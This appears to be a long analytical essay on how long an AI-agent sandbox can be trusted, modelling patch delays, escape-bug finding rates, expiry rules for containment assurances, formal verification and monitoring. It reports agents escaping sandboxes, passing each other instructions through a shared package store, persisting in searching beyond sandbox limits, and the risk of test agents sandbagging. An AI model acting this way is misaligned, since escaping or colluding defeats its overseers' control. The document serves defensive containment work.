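| Stage | Time taken | Measured on |
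|---|---|---|
| Report to fix | 11 days (median) | 369 reports about JavaScript packages |
| Report to fix | 9 days | Copy Fail, 2026 |
| Fix to public disclosure | Over 7 days in more than half of cases | 3,094 open-source flaws, up to 2016 |
| Upstream fix to distribution package | 48 days | Copy Fail in Ubuntu's 6.17 kernel, 2026 |
| Time to patch | 43 days (median) | Organisations in Verizon's 2026 report |

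The first figure comes from earlier research cited in *Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects* (Sridharkumar, Al Hajj Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026). The paper also cites a less favourable result for Python packages, whose developers fixed 41% of the reported flaws only after the flaws became public.

The third row comes from *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches* (Li and Paxson, 2017), which examined 4,080 fixes in 682 open-source projects. Developers had written a fix for 78.8% of the flaws by the day of disclosure. About 6% of all the flaws (26.4% of those not fixed by disclosure) still had no fix 30 days later. Developers prioritized serious flaws, fixing 88.1% of the high-severity ones before disclosure but only 58.8% of the low-severity ones.

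None of these studies separately measured the second stage, from fix to release. Li and Paxson's third-row figure is a reasonable substitute, because open-source projects usually wait until their next release to ship fixes and announce the flaws shortly afterwards. The fix is visible in the public code during that wait, so W often starts a week or more before the announcement. For Copy Fail, it started four weeks before.

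Installation is often the slowest stage. Heaton (2026), in *Patching by severity is over. Here's what replaces it*, quotes Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, which found that the median time to patch rose from 32 to 43 days. According to Tenable, organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, down from 38% the year before. If most of these flaws never got a full fix, the 43 days probably describe only the patches that organisations did install. Attackers are known to use these flaws, so others may well take longer to patch.

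An operator who waited for Ubuntu's Copy Fail package and then took another 43 days to install it would have run the flawed kernel for 91 days after the fix became public.

### Fixes without a security label

Most servers run an older version of the kernel, into which a distribution or a stable-branch maintainer copies selected fixes from newer versions. This is called backporting. If a developer describes a change that fixes a security flaw as a clean-up or an ordinary bug fix, it may never be backported, and the flaw stays in the older version after it has been fixed upstream. One of the four flaws in the Trail of Bits escape was a similar case.

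Sridharkumar and colleagues studied vulnerabilities that took unusually long to become public. Of 20,951 CVEs, 15.4% entered the US national vulnerability database at least a year after their first trace in the project's records. In a sample of 94 of these, developers took a median of 9 days to write a fix, but the public notice took a median of 619 days. For six of the 94, the fix came a median of 214 days before anyone had reported a vulnerability. The researchers see this pattern as a sign of silent fixes, which developers make without telling users about the flaw.

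The 619-day figure comes from cases that the researchers chose because they were delayed, so most flaws become public much sooner. Li and Paxson found that entries also reached the database late, a median of 27 days after the earliest public mention they could trace.

New rules for the Linux kernel may make labels less informative. Rudra (2026) reports in *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences* that the text accompanying a public fix should now leave out how an attacker could exploit the bug, and that the program that triggers the bug stays private. This withholds help from attackers but also gives operators and distributors less reason to treat the fix as urgent. The kernel project partly makes up for this by assigning CVE numbers liberally.

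Attackers depend less than they used to on how a patch is described. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) cites a November report from Google, which said that criminals use language models and agents to work backwards from security patches to the flaws. If a model can recognise a security fix from the code alone, a vague description mainly misleads defenders who rely on it.

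An operator can avoid the problem by installing every stable update instead of choosing among the fixes. But this makes many more changes to the host, and each one could break something.

### How many known flaws are open at once

Suppose that r flaws good enough for an escape become public each year, and that each one stays open on a particular host for a time W. The flaws open today are those that became public within the last W, so their average number is

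rW.

With r = 12 a year and W = 30 days (0.082 years), the average is 0.99. If the flaws become public independently of one another, the chance that none did so within the last W is e^(−rW). The chance that at least one is open is therefore

1 − e^(−rW).

| Patch window | r = 3 a year | r = 12 a year | r = 50 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.8% | 3% | 13% |
| 3 days | 2% | 9% | 34% |
| 14 days | 11% | 37% | 85% |
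| 30 days | 22% | 63% | 98% |
| 43 days | 30% | 76% | 99.7% |

At 12 flaws a year, shortening the window from 30 days to 3 reduces the chance from 63% to 9%.

Nobody publishes r for any sandbox, but the kernel's records suggest that 12 a year is plausible for a container. *Число исправляемых CVE в ядре Linux приблизилось к 2000 на релиз* (2026) reproduces Greg Kroah-Hartman's counts of CVEs fixed per kernel release, which were about 500 up to version 6.19, over 1,000 from version 7.0 and over 1,500 in version 7.2. A release appears every nine or ten weeks, so 1,500 per release is about 8,000 a year. An r of 12 would require only about one in 700 of these to work from inside a container. For VMs, at least two guest-to-host flaws in Linux became public between July and October 2026, or about six a year if that pace continued.

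Searching for bugs raises r as a side effect, because each flaw that defenders find and fix moves from the latent group to the published group. If r triples, W has to fall by two-thirds to keep the risk from known flaws the same. The number of escape bugs has probably grown, though by less than the number of kernel CVEs, many of which are ordinary bugs.

The W in the formula is an average, so a few slow patches can raise it a lot. Suppose an operator patches 90% of escape bugs in 3 days, but the other 10% stay open for a year because their fixes had no security label. The median is still 3 days, but the average is 39 days. The chance that at least one flaw is open is then 72%, compared with 9% if every bug were patched in 3 days.

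Fixes that don't work have a similar effect. Li and Paxson looked for flaws that had needed more than one fix, set aside those whose fixes were all finished within a day, and examined 50 of the remaining 440. In 26 cases the first fix left part of the flaw open, and in 17 it caused a new error. This sample implies that about 7% of all security fixes in the collection were incomplete and about 5% caused new errors. Both figures are probably too low, because the method detected a follow-up fix only if its description mentioned the original fix or the CVE number.

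Developers took a median of 181.5 days to finish an incomplete fix. If 7% of fixes leave a usable hole for that long, those fixes add about 13 days to the average W. An operator who installs every patch within 3 days would then have an effective window of about 16 days and, at 12 flaws a year, a 40% chance of having a flaw open. This estimate is pessimistic because somebody has to notice that the fix was incomplete before an agent can benefit.

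Flaws that become public in batches also don't fit the formula. SC Media's *Linux kernel security faces challenge with surge in CVEs* (2026) reports that the kernel's developers published 432 CVEs in two days in July 2026. If the 12 escape bugs a year arrived in three batches of four, and each stayed open for 30 days, the chance that any were open at a given time would fall from 63% to 22%. The average number open would stay the same, so an agent that arrived while a batch was open would have several to choose from.

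### How soon attackers use a published flaw

Heaton quotes an estimate by the security company Checkmarx that the median time from a flaw's disclosure to its exploitation fell from 840 days in 2018 to less than two days in 2026. Checkmarx expects it to reach one minute by 2028. Verizon puts the median time to patch at 43 days.

The drop from 840 days may be exaggerated. If the estimate groups flaws by the year of their disclosure, the recent ones have not had time to be exploited late, and the median will rise as slower cases come in. The estimate also leaves out flaws that nobody exploits. Of the 100,000 CVEs disclosed in 2026, 1,363 (1.4%) were known to have been used in attacks, according to figures from the security company VulnCheck in The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026).

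There is better evidence that exploitation can be fast when somebody tries. A working demonstration of Copy Fail was public within a day. The agent in the Trail of Bits test took about an hour to build an exploit for a published flaw, though the exploit only crashed the host.

When exploits arrive within days, the benefit of faster patching depends on how long the agent runs. The formula 1 − e^(−rW) gives the chance that a flaw is open at one particular moment, which suits an agent that runs briefly and then stops. An agent that runs all year will be there when every new flaw comes out. Suppose it tries to use each one and needs m days on average, with the time varying randomly in the same way as the search times in earlier estimates. The number of flaws it can use before the fix arrives is then

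r(1 − e^(−W/m))

per year. The table assumes 12 flaws a year and an average of two days to use one.

| Patch window | Chance that a flaw is open at a given moment | Flaws used before the fix, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 63% | 12.0 |
| 14 days | 37% | 12.0 |
| 3 days | 9% | 9.3 |
| 1 day | 3% | 4.7 |
| 6 hours | 0.8% | 1.4 |

For a brief task, cutting the time to patch from 30 days to 3 removes most of the risk. For an agent that runs continuously and watches for new flaws, the same cut prevents fewer than a quarter of the escapes. Faster patching helps much against such an agent only if the patch is applied before the agent can exploit the flaw. The last column is a worst case, since few agents would learn of every flaw at once and try them all.

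### Official deadlines

CISA (2026) issued a directive on patching to US federal agencies on 10 June, warning that AI may further shorten the time between a patch's release and the first attacks. Mascellino (2026) explains in *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity* that agencies no longer have to rank flaws by the usual severity score. They instead ask whether the affected system is publicly reachable, whether the flaw is in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, whether an attacker could automate every step, and whether an attack would give partial or total control.

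The answers lead to one of four deadlines. The shortest, for the most dangerous combinations, is three days. The longest lets an agency wait until the system's next scheduled major upgrade, according to CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*. The aim is to let agencies concentrate on the most dangerous flaws and put off the rest. Agencies must meet the deadlines in every case from about 7 December 2026.

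For the most urgent patches, agencies must also check whether attackers got in before the patch was installed, because a patch rarely removes an intruder. Similarly, patching a sandbox flaw stops agents from escaping through it but does nothing about an agent that has already escaped.

Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* explains that the directive's deadlines depend on whether a system is exposed to the public, so taking a system off the internet can change its deadline. This rule makes sense for outside attackers but fits sandbox hosts poorly. A contained agent is already running on the host and can reach a flaw in the host's kernel whether or not the host has a public address. An operator who borrows CISA's rules for a fleet of agents should therefore treat every sandbox host as exposed.

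The catalogue can also be slow. Its patching deadlines start when somebody reports an attack, so they can't protect the first victim. OpenAI's agents used a published kernel flaw on 19 July, but CISA's recommended date for patching it was 30 August, six weeks later, according to SecurityWeek.

### New release schedules

Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, has changed its kernel release schedule repeatedly. It once aimed for a release every three weeks. According to its *Ubuntu Kernel 4/2 SRU Cycle Announcement*, urgent fixes and faults found in testing often disrupted the start of a cycle and forced the team to extend it. When an urgent fix extended a cycle, the other fixes in it were delayed. Canonical then moved to a four-week cycle, with an extra release every two weeks for flaws rated critical or high.

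In September 2026, Canonical announced a single two-week cycle for all fixes. Slashdot's *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs* (2026) attributes the change to the growing number of CVEs and the demand for faster fixes. Critical fixes already had a two-week schedule, so the change should help most with fixes that nobody had recognised as critical, including unlabelled ones.

With a two-week cycle, a fix waits between two and four weeks if each cycle takes only the fixes that are ready when it starts and releases them when it ends. Building and testing take time even when a flaw is urgent. Canonical brought its Copy Fail cycle forward to 3 May (*Change in s2026.04.13 Security Cycle Schedule*, 2026), but still needed 16 days to publish the package for the 6.17 kernel.

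For this reason, Canonical also aims to publish a safe workaround, where one exists, within 24 to 48 hours of disclosure. A workaround that switches off the affected component would shorten the sandbox's exposure from weeks to about two days, as long as the operator doesn't need that component and applies the workaround promptly.

The kernel's developers have moved towards working in public. Because people so often find the same bugs, reporters must treat bugs found with AI as public from the start. They post the fix on open mailing lists but privately send the maintainers the report and the program that triggers the bug. Rudra points out that fixes posted in public get automatic tests and review, which private fixes miss at first.

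This should produce better fixes sooner, but W now starts when the developer posts the fix for review, before anyone can install it. That does little harm if others have already found the flaw, as the developers assume. Otherwise, the policy gives an attentive agent some extra days to exploit the flaw.

### The backlog

Faster schedules work only if maintainers can keep up. The June 2026 version of the kernel's security documentation describes an overload of AI-assisted reports, some so poor that maintainers ignore them. It adds that most reports sent to the security team concern ordinary bugs. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release* reports that maintainers described themselves as "completely overwhelmed" by the time kernel releases were approaching 2,000 fixed CVEs each.

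The operators who install the patches have the same problem. Microsoft addressed more than 1,200 vulnerabilities in November 2026, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, according to The Straits Times. After the 432 kernel CVEs in July, Jan Schaumann, a security architect at Akamai, argued that reviewing each one was becoming impractical. He suggested updating every machine once a week instead, though he acknowledged that long test procedures and contracts make this hard for large organisations. With weekly updates, the last stage would take at most seven days and 3.5 on average.

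In November, Linus Torvalds suggested that the worst of the flood of AI-prompted Linux patches might be over, according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress* reports that the kernel's BPF component received more AI-written fixes than bug reports. But Justin Cappos, a computer scientist at New York University, told Grantham-Philips and colleagues that AI is still worse at fixing flaws than at exploiting them. Even if that changes, somebody must still test each fix and restart the machines.

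### The case against patching faster

Every patch changes a working system, and some patches break it. On 17 November 2026, a classified network at the US National Security Agency (NSA) went offline. The agency said the cause was scheduled maintenance. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, more specifically blamed the rush to patch PHP after AI had helped find serious flaws in it. He said some patched systems did "not come back up" as expected.

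The outage was one of several that month. Yuval Itzchakov, whose company sells automated attack testing, told Reuters that organisations install emergency patches in core systems within hours, often without full testing. US Secretary of State Marco Rubio said patching was causing short-term disruption.

Most of the other outages are weaker evidence against patching quickly. The US government said it had seen no sign that the outages were connected, and neither Apple nor JPMorgan Chase blamed an urgent security patch. Microsoft traced its outage partly to a defect in a network fix that it had begun to install in the summer. Months of gradual use had not revealed the defect, so a slower schedule might not have helped.

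If Li and Paxson's 5% rate roughly held for 8,000 kernel fixes a year, about 400 of them would introduce a new error. Few of these errors would affect any particular host, because most kernel code supports hardware and features that the host doesn't use. But an operator can't easily tell in advance which errors will affect their host.

People often delay installing a fix so that others discover its problems first. Developers took a median of 33 days to repair a harmful fix, so if repairs arrive at a steady rate, waiting a week would avoid only about 14% of harmful fixes and add seven days to W. Waiting works much better for severe faults, such as a machine that won't start, because people notice those within hours.

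A staged rollout takes advantage of this. The operator might patch 5% of the hosts at once, another 25% after a day if nothing has gone wrong, and the rest after two days. The average delay is about 1.7 days, and a patch that stops machines from starting would disable only 5% of the hosts. Hosts in the later groups stay vulnerable for longer, so the operator should first patch those running the most capable or least trusted agents.

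Restarting a host also interrupts whatever it is doing. Live patching avoids this by changing the kernel in memory while it runs. Canonical sells this as Livepatch, and its *Beyond Mythos* says the service applies permanent kernel fixes without a restart. Live patching removes the delay between installing a fix and running it, but somebody still has to write and test the live version of each fix.

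Sandbox operators can also pause the agents when a serious flaw becomes public and resume once the host has the fix, an option that a bank or an air traffic network lacks. In the example of the agent that runs all year, pausing within six hours of each disclosure would cut the usable flaws from 12 a year to 1.4. The interruption may be expensive, and pausing can't help with a silent fix because there is no disclosure to react to.

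Removing features reduces the number of patches needed. Kroah-Hartman recently removed one driver from the kernel in response to bug reports from language models, according to Rudra. Operators can do the same on a smaller scale with their own kernels. Halving r lowers the average number of open flaws as much as halving W, and later patches to the removed code can't cause outages.

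## How long an assurance of containment stays valid

An assurance of containment is a claim with a risk limit and an expiry date. For example, a developer might claim that the chance of an agent having found an escape bug will stay below 5% until 20 March. The claim needs an expiry date because, if there are bugs to find and the agent keeps searching, the chance eventually exceeds any limit. Patching promptly or using a smaller kernel makes an escape less likely, but neither gives a date after which the developer should stop trusting the sandbox.

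### From a finding rate to an expiry date

If an agent finds usable escape bugs at a constant rate g, the chance that it has found at least one by time t is 1 − e^(−gt). The assurance lifespan, L, is the time at which this chance reaches the risk limit p:

L = −ln(1 − p)/g.

| Expected finds | 1% limit | 5% limit | 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per ten years | 37 days | 187 days | 385 days |
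| One per year | 3.7 days | 19 days | 38 days |
| Twelve per year | 7 hours | 1.6 days | 3.2 days |

With a 5% limit, an assurance of containment stays valid for about a twentieth of the average time to the first find. The next table applies this ratio to the earlier estimates.

| Sandbox | Who searches | Average time to the first find | Lifespan at a 5% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container | An agent spending $1,000 a day | 13 to 128 days | 16 hours to 6.6 days |
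| Ordinary VM | GPT-5.6-Cyber and its helper agents | 3.3 hours to 20 days | 10 minutes to 1 day |
| Minimal VM | All entrants in Vercel's contest | 2.5 days to 18 months | 3 hours to 28 days |

These lifespans are for agents that search full-time. A sandbox would last a hundred times as long against an agent that spends 1% of its effort searching. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, relays the conclusion of the Trail of Bits test that a standard VM can no longer hold an agent with strong hacking skills. A lifespan of at most a day supports that conclusion.

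A developer who is unsure of g should not calculate the lifespan from the average time to the first find. Suppose the rate is equally likely to be one find per ten years or twelve per year. The chance of a find then reaches 5% after about three days, because nearly all the early risk comes from the possibility that the rate is high. The average time to the first find is about five years, which would wrongly suggest a lifespan of 94 days.

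If improvements in the agent doubled g every 4.7 months, a lifespan of 187 days would fall to 133, but one of 19 days would fall to only 18.

The formula also assumes that the sandbox is sound when the clock starts. If there is a chance c that it is already open, perhaps because of a configuration error, the lifespan becomes

L = ln((1 − c)/(1 − p))/g.

With one expected find per year and a 5% limit, a 3% chance of such an error cuts the lifespan from 19 days to less than 8. If that chance is 5% or more, the assurance is never valid. The earlier example of 12 published escape flaws a year and a three-day patch window exceeds that limit, because there is a 9% chance that a known flaw is open at any given moment.

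Configuration errors are common enough to matter. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that a review of the company's recent internal evaluations found various misconfigurations that models had used. The review found no case in which a model broke through the boundary of its sandbox tooling to reach forbidden outside systems.

### What renews an assurance

If an agent finds flaws at a constant rate, a developer who knew it had found nothing in 19 days could extend the assurance for another 19 days at the same risk. But an agent can find a flaw without using it, so the absence of incidents is weak evidence that it has found nothing. A developer who kept extending the assurance on no other evidence would reach a 63% chance of failure after a year.

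Patching published flaws reduces the risk from them but provides no information about latent ones. Finding and fixing a latent flaw lowers g, but often only slightly. For example, if a sandbox with a 19-day lifespan has 20 escape bugs that are equally easy to find, fixing one extends that lifespan by about a day.

Rebuilding a compromised system does not always renew the assurance. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents first gained unintended internet access on 26 May, through the server that supplied their software packages. The company had "tested and validated" the sandbox beforehand, but the agents used previously unknown flaws in that server. After an outage in July, the security team closed one route, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the server. Agents regained internet access on 8 July, the day the company reported the rebuild complete.

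Green (2026) points out in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* that the rebuilt machine still had a kernel flaw that had been public for weeks, so the rebuild left both latent and published flaws in place. Green dates the agents' first probing to around April, which puts the first success four to eight weeks later. If that delay was typical for so many agents, a 5% assurance for the original sandbox would have lasted only 1.5 to 3 days.

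Long, unsuccessful attempts to escape are better grounds for renewal. If test agents search for S days and find nothing, the 95% upper limit on g is about 3/S. At a 5% risk limit, the lifespan is then at least

0.051 × S/3, or about S/58.

A developer therefore needs about 58 days of failed searching for each day of searching the assurance covers. With a 1% limit, the developer needs about 300 days.

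Anthropic now asks outside evaluators to run tests of this kind before an evaluation. The model under test should examine the sandbox's configuration and then try to escape, under close supervision and with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. Anthropic says this testing should ideally be long, because some evaluations involve hundreds or thousands of runs. For an evaluation of 1,000 one-hour runs, the 58-to-one ratio would require 58,000 hours of failed attempts if the agents searched for flaws the whole time, or 580 hours if they spent 1% of their time searching. The result also depends on the test agents trying as hard as they can, because holding back would make the sandbox look more secure than it is.

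Testing can continue while the agents work. If the developer searches k times as much as the agents, using the same model, and fixes each flaw immediately, the developer has a k/(k + 1) chance of finding any given flaw first. If there are 20 flaws and the developer searches 99 times as much, the agents still have an 18% chance of finding at least one first. Any delay in fixing a flaw gives the agents more time to find it.

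### Three expiry rules

A developer can let an assurance expire on a fixed date, after a particular event, or once agents have used up a budget of search effort. If an agent needs 1,000 days of searching on average to find an escape bug, and the developer accepts a 5% risk, a single agent can search for 51 days before the assurance expires.

A fixed-date rule ends the assurance on day 51. An event rule ends it when the developer introduces a stronger model, somebody publishes a flaw in the boundary, or the sandbox's configuration changes. A budget rule ends it when the agents have searched for a combined 51 days. The table gives the day each rule ends the assurance and the chance that containment has failed by then.

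| What happens | Fixed date | Event | Search budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | Day 51, 5% | Never ends | Day 51, 5% |
| Nine more agents start on day 10 | Day 51, 34% | Never ends | Day 14, 5% |
| A model four times as effective takes over on day 5 | Day 51, 17% | Day 5, 0.5% | Day 51, 17% |
| Somebody publishes a usable flaw on day 30 | Day 51, nearly 100% | Day 30, 3% | Day 51, nearly 100% |

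The last row assumes that the host stays unpatched and that the agent takes two days on average to use the flaw.

No single rule keeps the risk within 5% in every case, but ending the assurance at the earliest of the three dates does. An event rule is dangerous on its own because the assurance never expires if nothing visible happens, while the risk from hidden flaws keeps growing.

An event rule also needs a broad definition of a stronger model, because a new model can shorten the lifespan by being more persistent, even if it is no better at finding flaws. In July 2026 OpenAI wrote that its earlier models would stop when they ran into the limits of a sandbox, whereas a new model often kept trying, including by looking for ways to act outside it.

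Changes during a task may also affect how long an assurance stays valid. Daniel Alabi, an engineering professor at the University of Illinois, argues in *When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026) that OpenAI relied on a static assessment from the start of its test. He says each change in a long task should lead to a new assessment of what the model can do, which tools it can use and whether it should continue.

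A search budget is the hardest rule to apply, because the developer can measure how much computation an agent uses but not how much of it the agent uses to search for flaws. Counting all the agent's computation as search is safe but uses up the budget quickly. Monitoring the agent's reasoning could give a closer estimate.

The developer must also decide which agents share a budget. Willison (2026) quotes Green's observation that OpenAI's agents were isolated in separate sandboxes but left each other instructions in a shared package store. Those agents were in effect conducting one large search. If each of 1,000 sandboxes had its own budget of 51 days, the agents would have had 51,000 days in total, 1,000 times the safe amount.

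### Certificates

Makers of security products have long used fixed expiry dates. The Common Criteria are an international standard under which independent laboratories evaluate products and national authorities certify them. Certificates are valid for five years by default, but *Certificate Validity* (2021), from the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, calls this "administrative validity", for tasks such as listing products and archiving evidence, and says it should not be taken as a statement about resistance to attack.

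A five-year certificate would serve as a 5% assurance of containment only if the average time to the first find were about 97 years. All the estimates for sandboxes are far shorter.

The European Union's version of the scheme, EUCC, also limits certificates to five years unless a national authority approves longer, according to JD Supra. Each certificate reflects one of five levels of vulnerability assessment, which indicate how much work the evaluators did to test the product's resistance. The level provides a record of search effort like the one a budget rule needs, but it covers only the evaluators' search at the time of certification, not what attackers do later.

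Under an amendment by the European Commission (2025), the EU scheme also calls for re-evaluation after a major change, defined as a change to the product or its environment that may reduce the assurance. It's unclear whether the release of a much stronger AI model would count, since such a model can shorten a sandbox's lifespan without changing the product or the system around it.

### Safety cases and company policies

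A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends them for advanced models, partly because they can adapt as capabilities and safeguards change. It leaves open when and how developers should update a safety case after deployment. The lifespan formula offers an answer for the part of a safety case that depends on a sandbox, provided the developer states g and the evidence for it.

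The main AI companies' policies schedule risk reviews both at regular intervals and after certain events. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. These deadlines apply to reports on overall risk, so Anthropic may test a particular sandbox much sooner.

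The same intervals would be long if used as expiry dates for a sandbox. At an expected rate of one flaw found per year, the chance of failure would be 8% after 30 days, 22% after three months and 39% after six months.

However, shorter intervals leave less time for each round of testing. In a history of the policy's versions, Anthropic (2026) explains that it once required evaluations every three months and finished one round three days late. The company extended the interval to six months in October 2024 to avoid rushed, lower-quality work. A developer that re-tests a sandbox every week might face the same problem unless most of the testing is automated.

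Anthropic's newer guidance for cyber evaluations is much closer to what a short-lived assurance requires. Under it, evaluators should verify the sandbox's configuration before every evaluation. Anthropic introduced the guidance after three incidents in which models reached the internet through a misconfigured environment run by an outside company, and it now follows the same practices internally.

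OpenAI's written policy changed more slowly than its practice. The second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025, and in May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still called it the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. After the Hugging Face incident, the company in effect applied an event rule. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI paused the use of its frontier models in research clusters for tasks that could run code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed each type of work separately before allowing it to resume. OpenAI also said it would revise the framework.

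OpenAI added further restrictions after determining on 7 August that Astra, a stronger upcoming model, might have critical cyber capabilities. It now requires its strictest security for work involving Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that a large training run restarted on 28 August, 40 days after the company detected the intrusion into its own systems.

OpenAI is also investing in automated tests in which its models continuously attack the boundaries of its research environment. If it recorded how much the models searched and what they found, it could estimate g and keep updating the lifespan. Neither OpenAI's announcement nor Anthropic's guidance gives a numerical risk limit or a period for which a successful test remains valid.

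### Formal verification

A search can only suggest that bugs are rare, whereas formal verification aims to rule them out. It does this by proving mathematically that a program meets its specification, a precise statement of what the program should do. If the proof's assumptions are true, the code it covers contains none of the flaws it rules out. The finding rate for those flaws is therefore zero, and a stronger model would not shorten the lifespan of this assurance.

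The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel (a small kernel that leaves jobs such as running device drivers to separate programs). A computer has checked a proof that seL4's C code behaves as specified. Its developers say the proof rules out whole classes of common errors, including writing past the end of a memory buffer and using a null pointer. On some processors, they have also proved that the kernel enforces isolation between programs and that the compiled code matches the C code.

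The strength of the guarantee depends on the hardware. seL4's *Frequently Asked Questions* says the proofs are most complete for 32-bit Arm processors. For x86 processors, which are common in servers, the proof covers the correctness of the C code but not the security properties or the compiled program.

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what the developers take for granted.

| Assumption | What could still go wrong |
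|---|---|
| About 340 lines of assembly code on Arm are correct | An error where programs enter or leave the kernel |
| Around 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct | The kernel starts in an unsafe state |
| The hardware works as described | A processor flaw breaks the isolation |
| Devices with direct access to memory behave properly | A device or its driver overwrites the kernel |
| The model includes every way information can leak | A program learns secrets from how long operations take |

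The assumption about devices matters for AI work because a graphics processor normally has direct access to memory. The developers' answer is to verify the drivers of such devices too.

A verified kernel doesn't make the whole sandbox verified. Andronick warns in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?* that a system built on a verified configuration of seL4 enforces isolation only if its designers set it up correctly and its other trusted parts work. The kernel's proof doesn't cover the ordinary software an agent also needs, such as network code and, in a VM, a program that imitates devices. A good design can still limit what a flaw in any of this software exposes.

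The formula for a sandbox that may already be open also applies here, with c as the chance that an essential assumption is false. Suppose a proof cuts the finding rate by 90%, from one find per year to one per ten years, and c is 1%. At a 5% limit, the lifespan rises from 19 days to about 150. If c is 5% or more, the proof isn't enough to meet the limit, however much code it covers.

Verified systems have stayed small because proofs take so much work. *PROMISE* (2026) notes that CertiKOS, another verified kernel, needed nearly 200,000 lines of proof for fewer than 7,000 lines of code. At that ratio of about 29 to one, Firecracker's 50,000 lines would need 1.4 million lines of proof, and QEMU's 1.4 million lines would need 40 million. A proof of Firecracker also wouldn't cover KVM and the rest of the host's kernel, where the flaw in Vercel's contest was.

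By early 2026, AI had begun to reduce the effort of writing proofs, mainly by adapting existing ones. In *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026), a human expert designed the proof for one part of a compiler, and a language model wrote the proofs for related parts. *KVerus* (2026) describes a system that wrote 1,387 lines of proof for the memory-management code of an operating system written in Rust. Those lines covered 23 previously unverified functions and made up 21% of the project's proof code. The system succeeded on 51% of tests drawn from whole software projects.

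Two other papers, from March and April 2026, were less encouraging. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* found that existing models could not prove a representative theorem from seL4, even after several rounds of correction. *PROMISE* described AI methods as still far from handling large verification projects. Models have become much better at formal proof since then, so these limits are probably out of date.

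Proofs that take little work to produce would help most with software that changes often, because changing one line of code can invalidate a proof. An event rule suits verified software, since the developer knows when the code or configuration changes and can withhold the new version until a computer has checked its proof. People would still have to decide what the specification should say and whether the hardware meets the proof's assumptions.

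### Limiting the harm from an escape

One can reasonably object to judging containment by the time to the first escape bug, because security engineers have never assumed that software is free of bugs. They keep the agent away from valuable systems, end its sessions quickly and log what it does, so that an escape causes little harm.

*How we contain Claude across products* describes Anthropic's use of this approach, which it calls capping the "blast radius". On Anthropic's website, for example, Claude runs code in a temporary gVisor container on isolated infrastructure. In Cowork, an agent for office work, the user's login credentials stay outside the VM.

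Suppose that a share h of escapes leads to serious harm before anyone stops the agent, and that the developer fixes the sandbox after each escape. Serious harm then occurs at the rate gh, and a claim that none will occur has a lifespan of

L = −ln(1 − p)/(gh).

If one escape in ten causes serious harm, an assurance against serious harm stays valid ten times as long as an assurance of containment. At one expected find per year and a 5% limit, that is 187 days instead of 19. The objection therefore supports a useful assurance about harm, but it does not extend the assurance of containment.

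The increase in lifespan depends on how quickly the developer responds. The table assumes that every escape triggers an alarm and that the time an escaped agent needs to cause serious harm varies randomly, with an average of either two hours or one day.

| Time until the agent is stopped | Lifespan if harm takes a day on average | Lifespan if harm takes two hours on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 15 months | 48 days |
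| 2.5 hours | 189 days | 26 days |
| 1 day | 30 days | 19 days |
| 40 days | 19 days | 19 days |

The 40 days in the last row run from the agents' first unintended internet access at OpenAI to the opening of a security incident on 5 July. An internal team had seen signs of this activity in late May, but the leaders responsible for the July response did not know its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. Logs limit the harm only if someone with the authority to stop the agents reads them.

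OpenAI has become faster since then. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) describes an agent that reached the internet from a training sandbox in September. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system finding a problem, and staff then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm or pause the activity. The company estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computation being monitored.

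A fast response helps less when the monitor misses some escapes. Anthropic says one of its automatic checks catches about 83% of cases in which its coding agent oversteps its instructions. If a monitor likewise missed 17% of escapes, and every missed escape led to serious harm, the 15 months in the table would fall to 92 days. Even an instant response to the other 83% would raise that only to 110 days. Deliberate escapes may be harder to catch than ordinary overstepping, and an agent that controls the host may be able to interfere with the logs.

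Strong isolation can make monitoring harder. Anthropic's business customers found that their security software could not monitor activity inside Cowork's VM. Administrators can retrieve logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges this is not the same as live monitoring.

Separation from valuable systems also failed in the OpenAI case because the package server connected the sandboxes to the internet and to one another. Agents used it to pass on discoveries, so ending one session did not erase what its agent had learned. OpenAI has since redesigned its networks so that a single compromised task or service should not provide access to the internet or other internal systems.

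Anthropic's experience suggests that such designs tend to fail in the parts a developer builds itself. The hypervisor, gVisor and the system-call filter had all been dependable, but a network filter built by Anthropic let data out. The filter allowed connections to Anthropic's own service, which an attacker could use to receive a user's files. The agent never left its sandbox, so even an accurate estimate of g would not have covered this failure.

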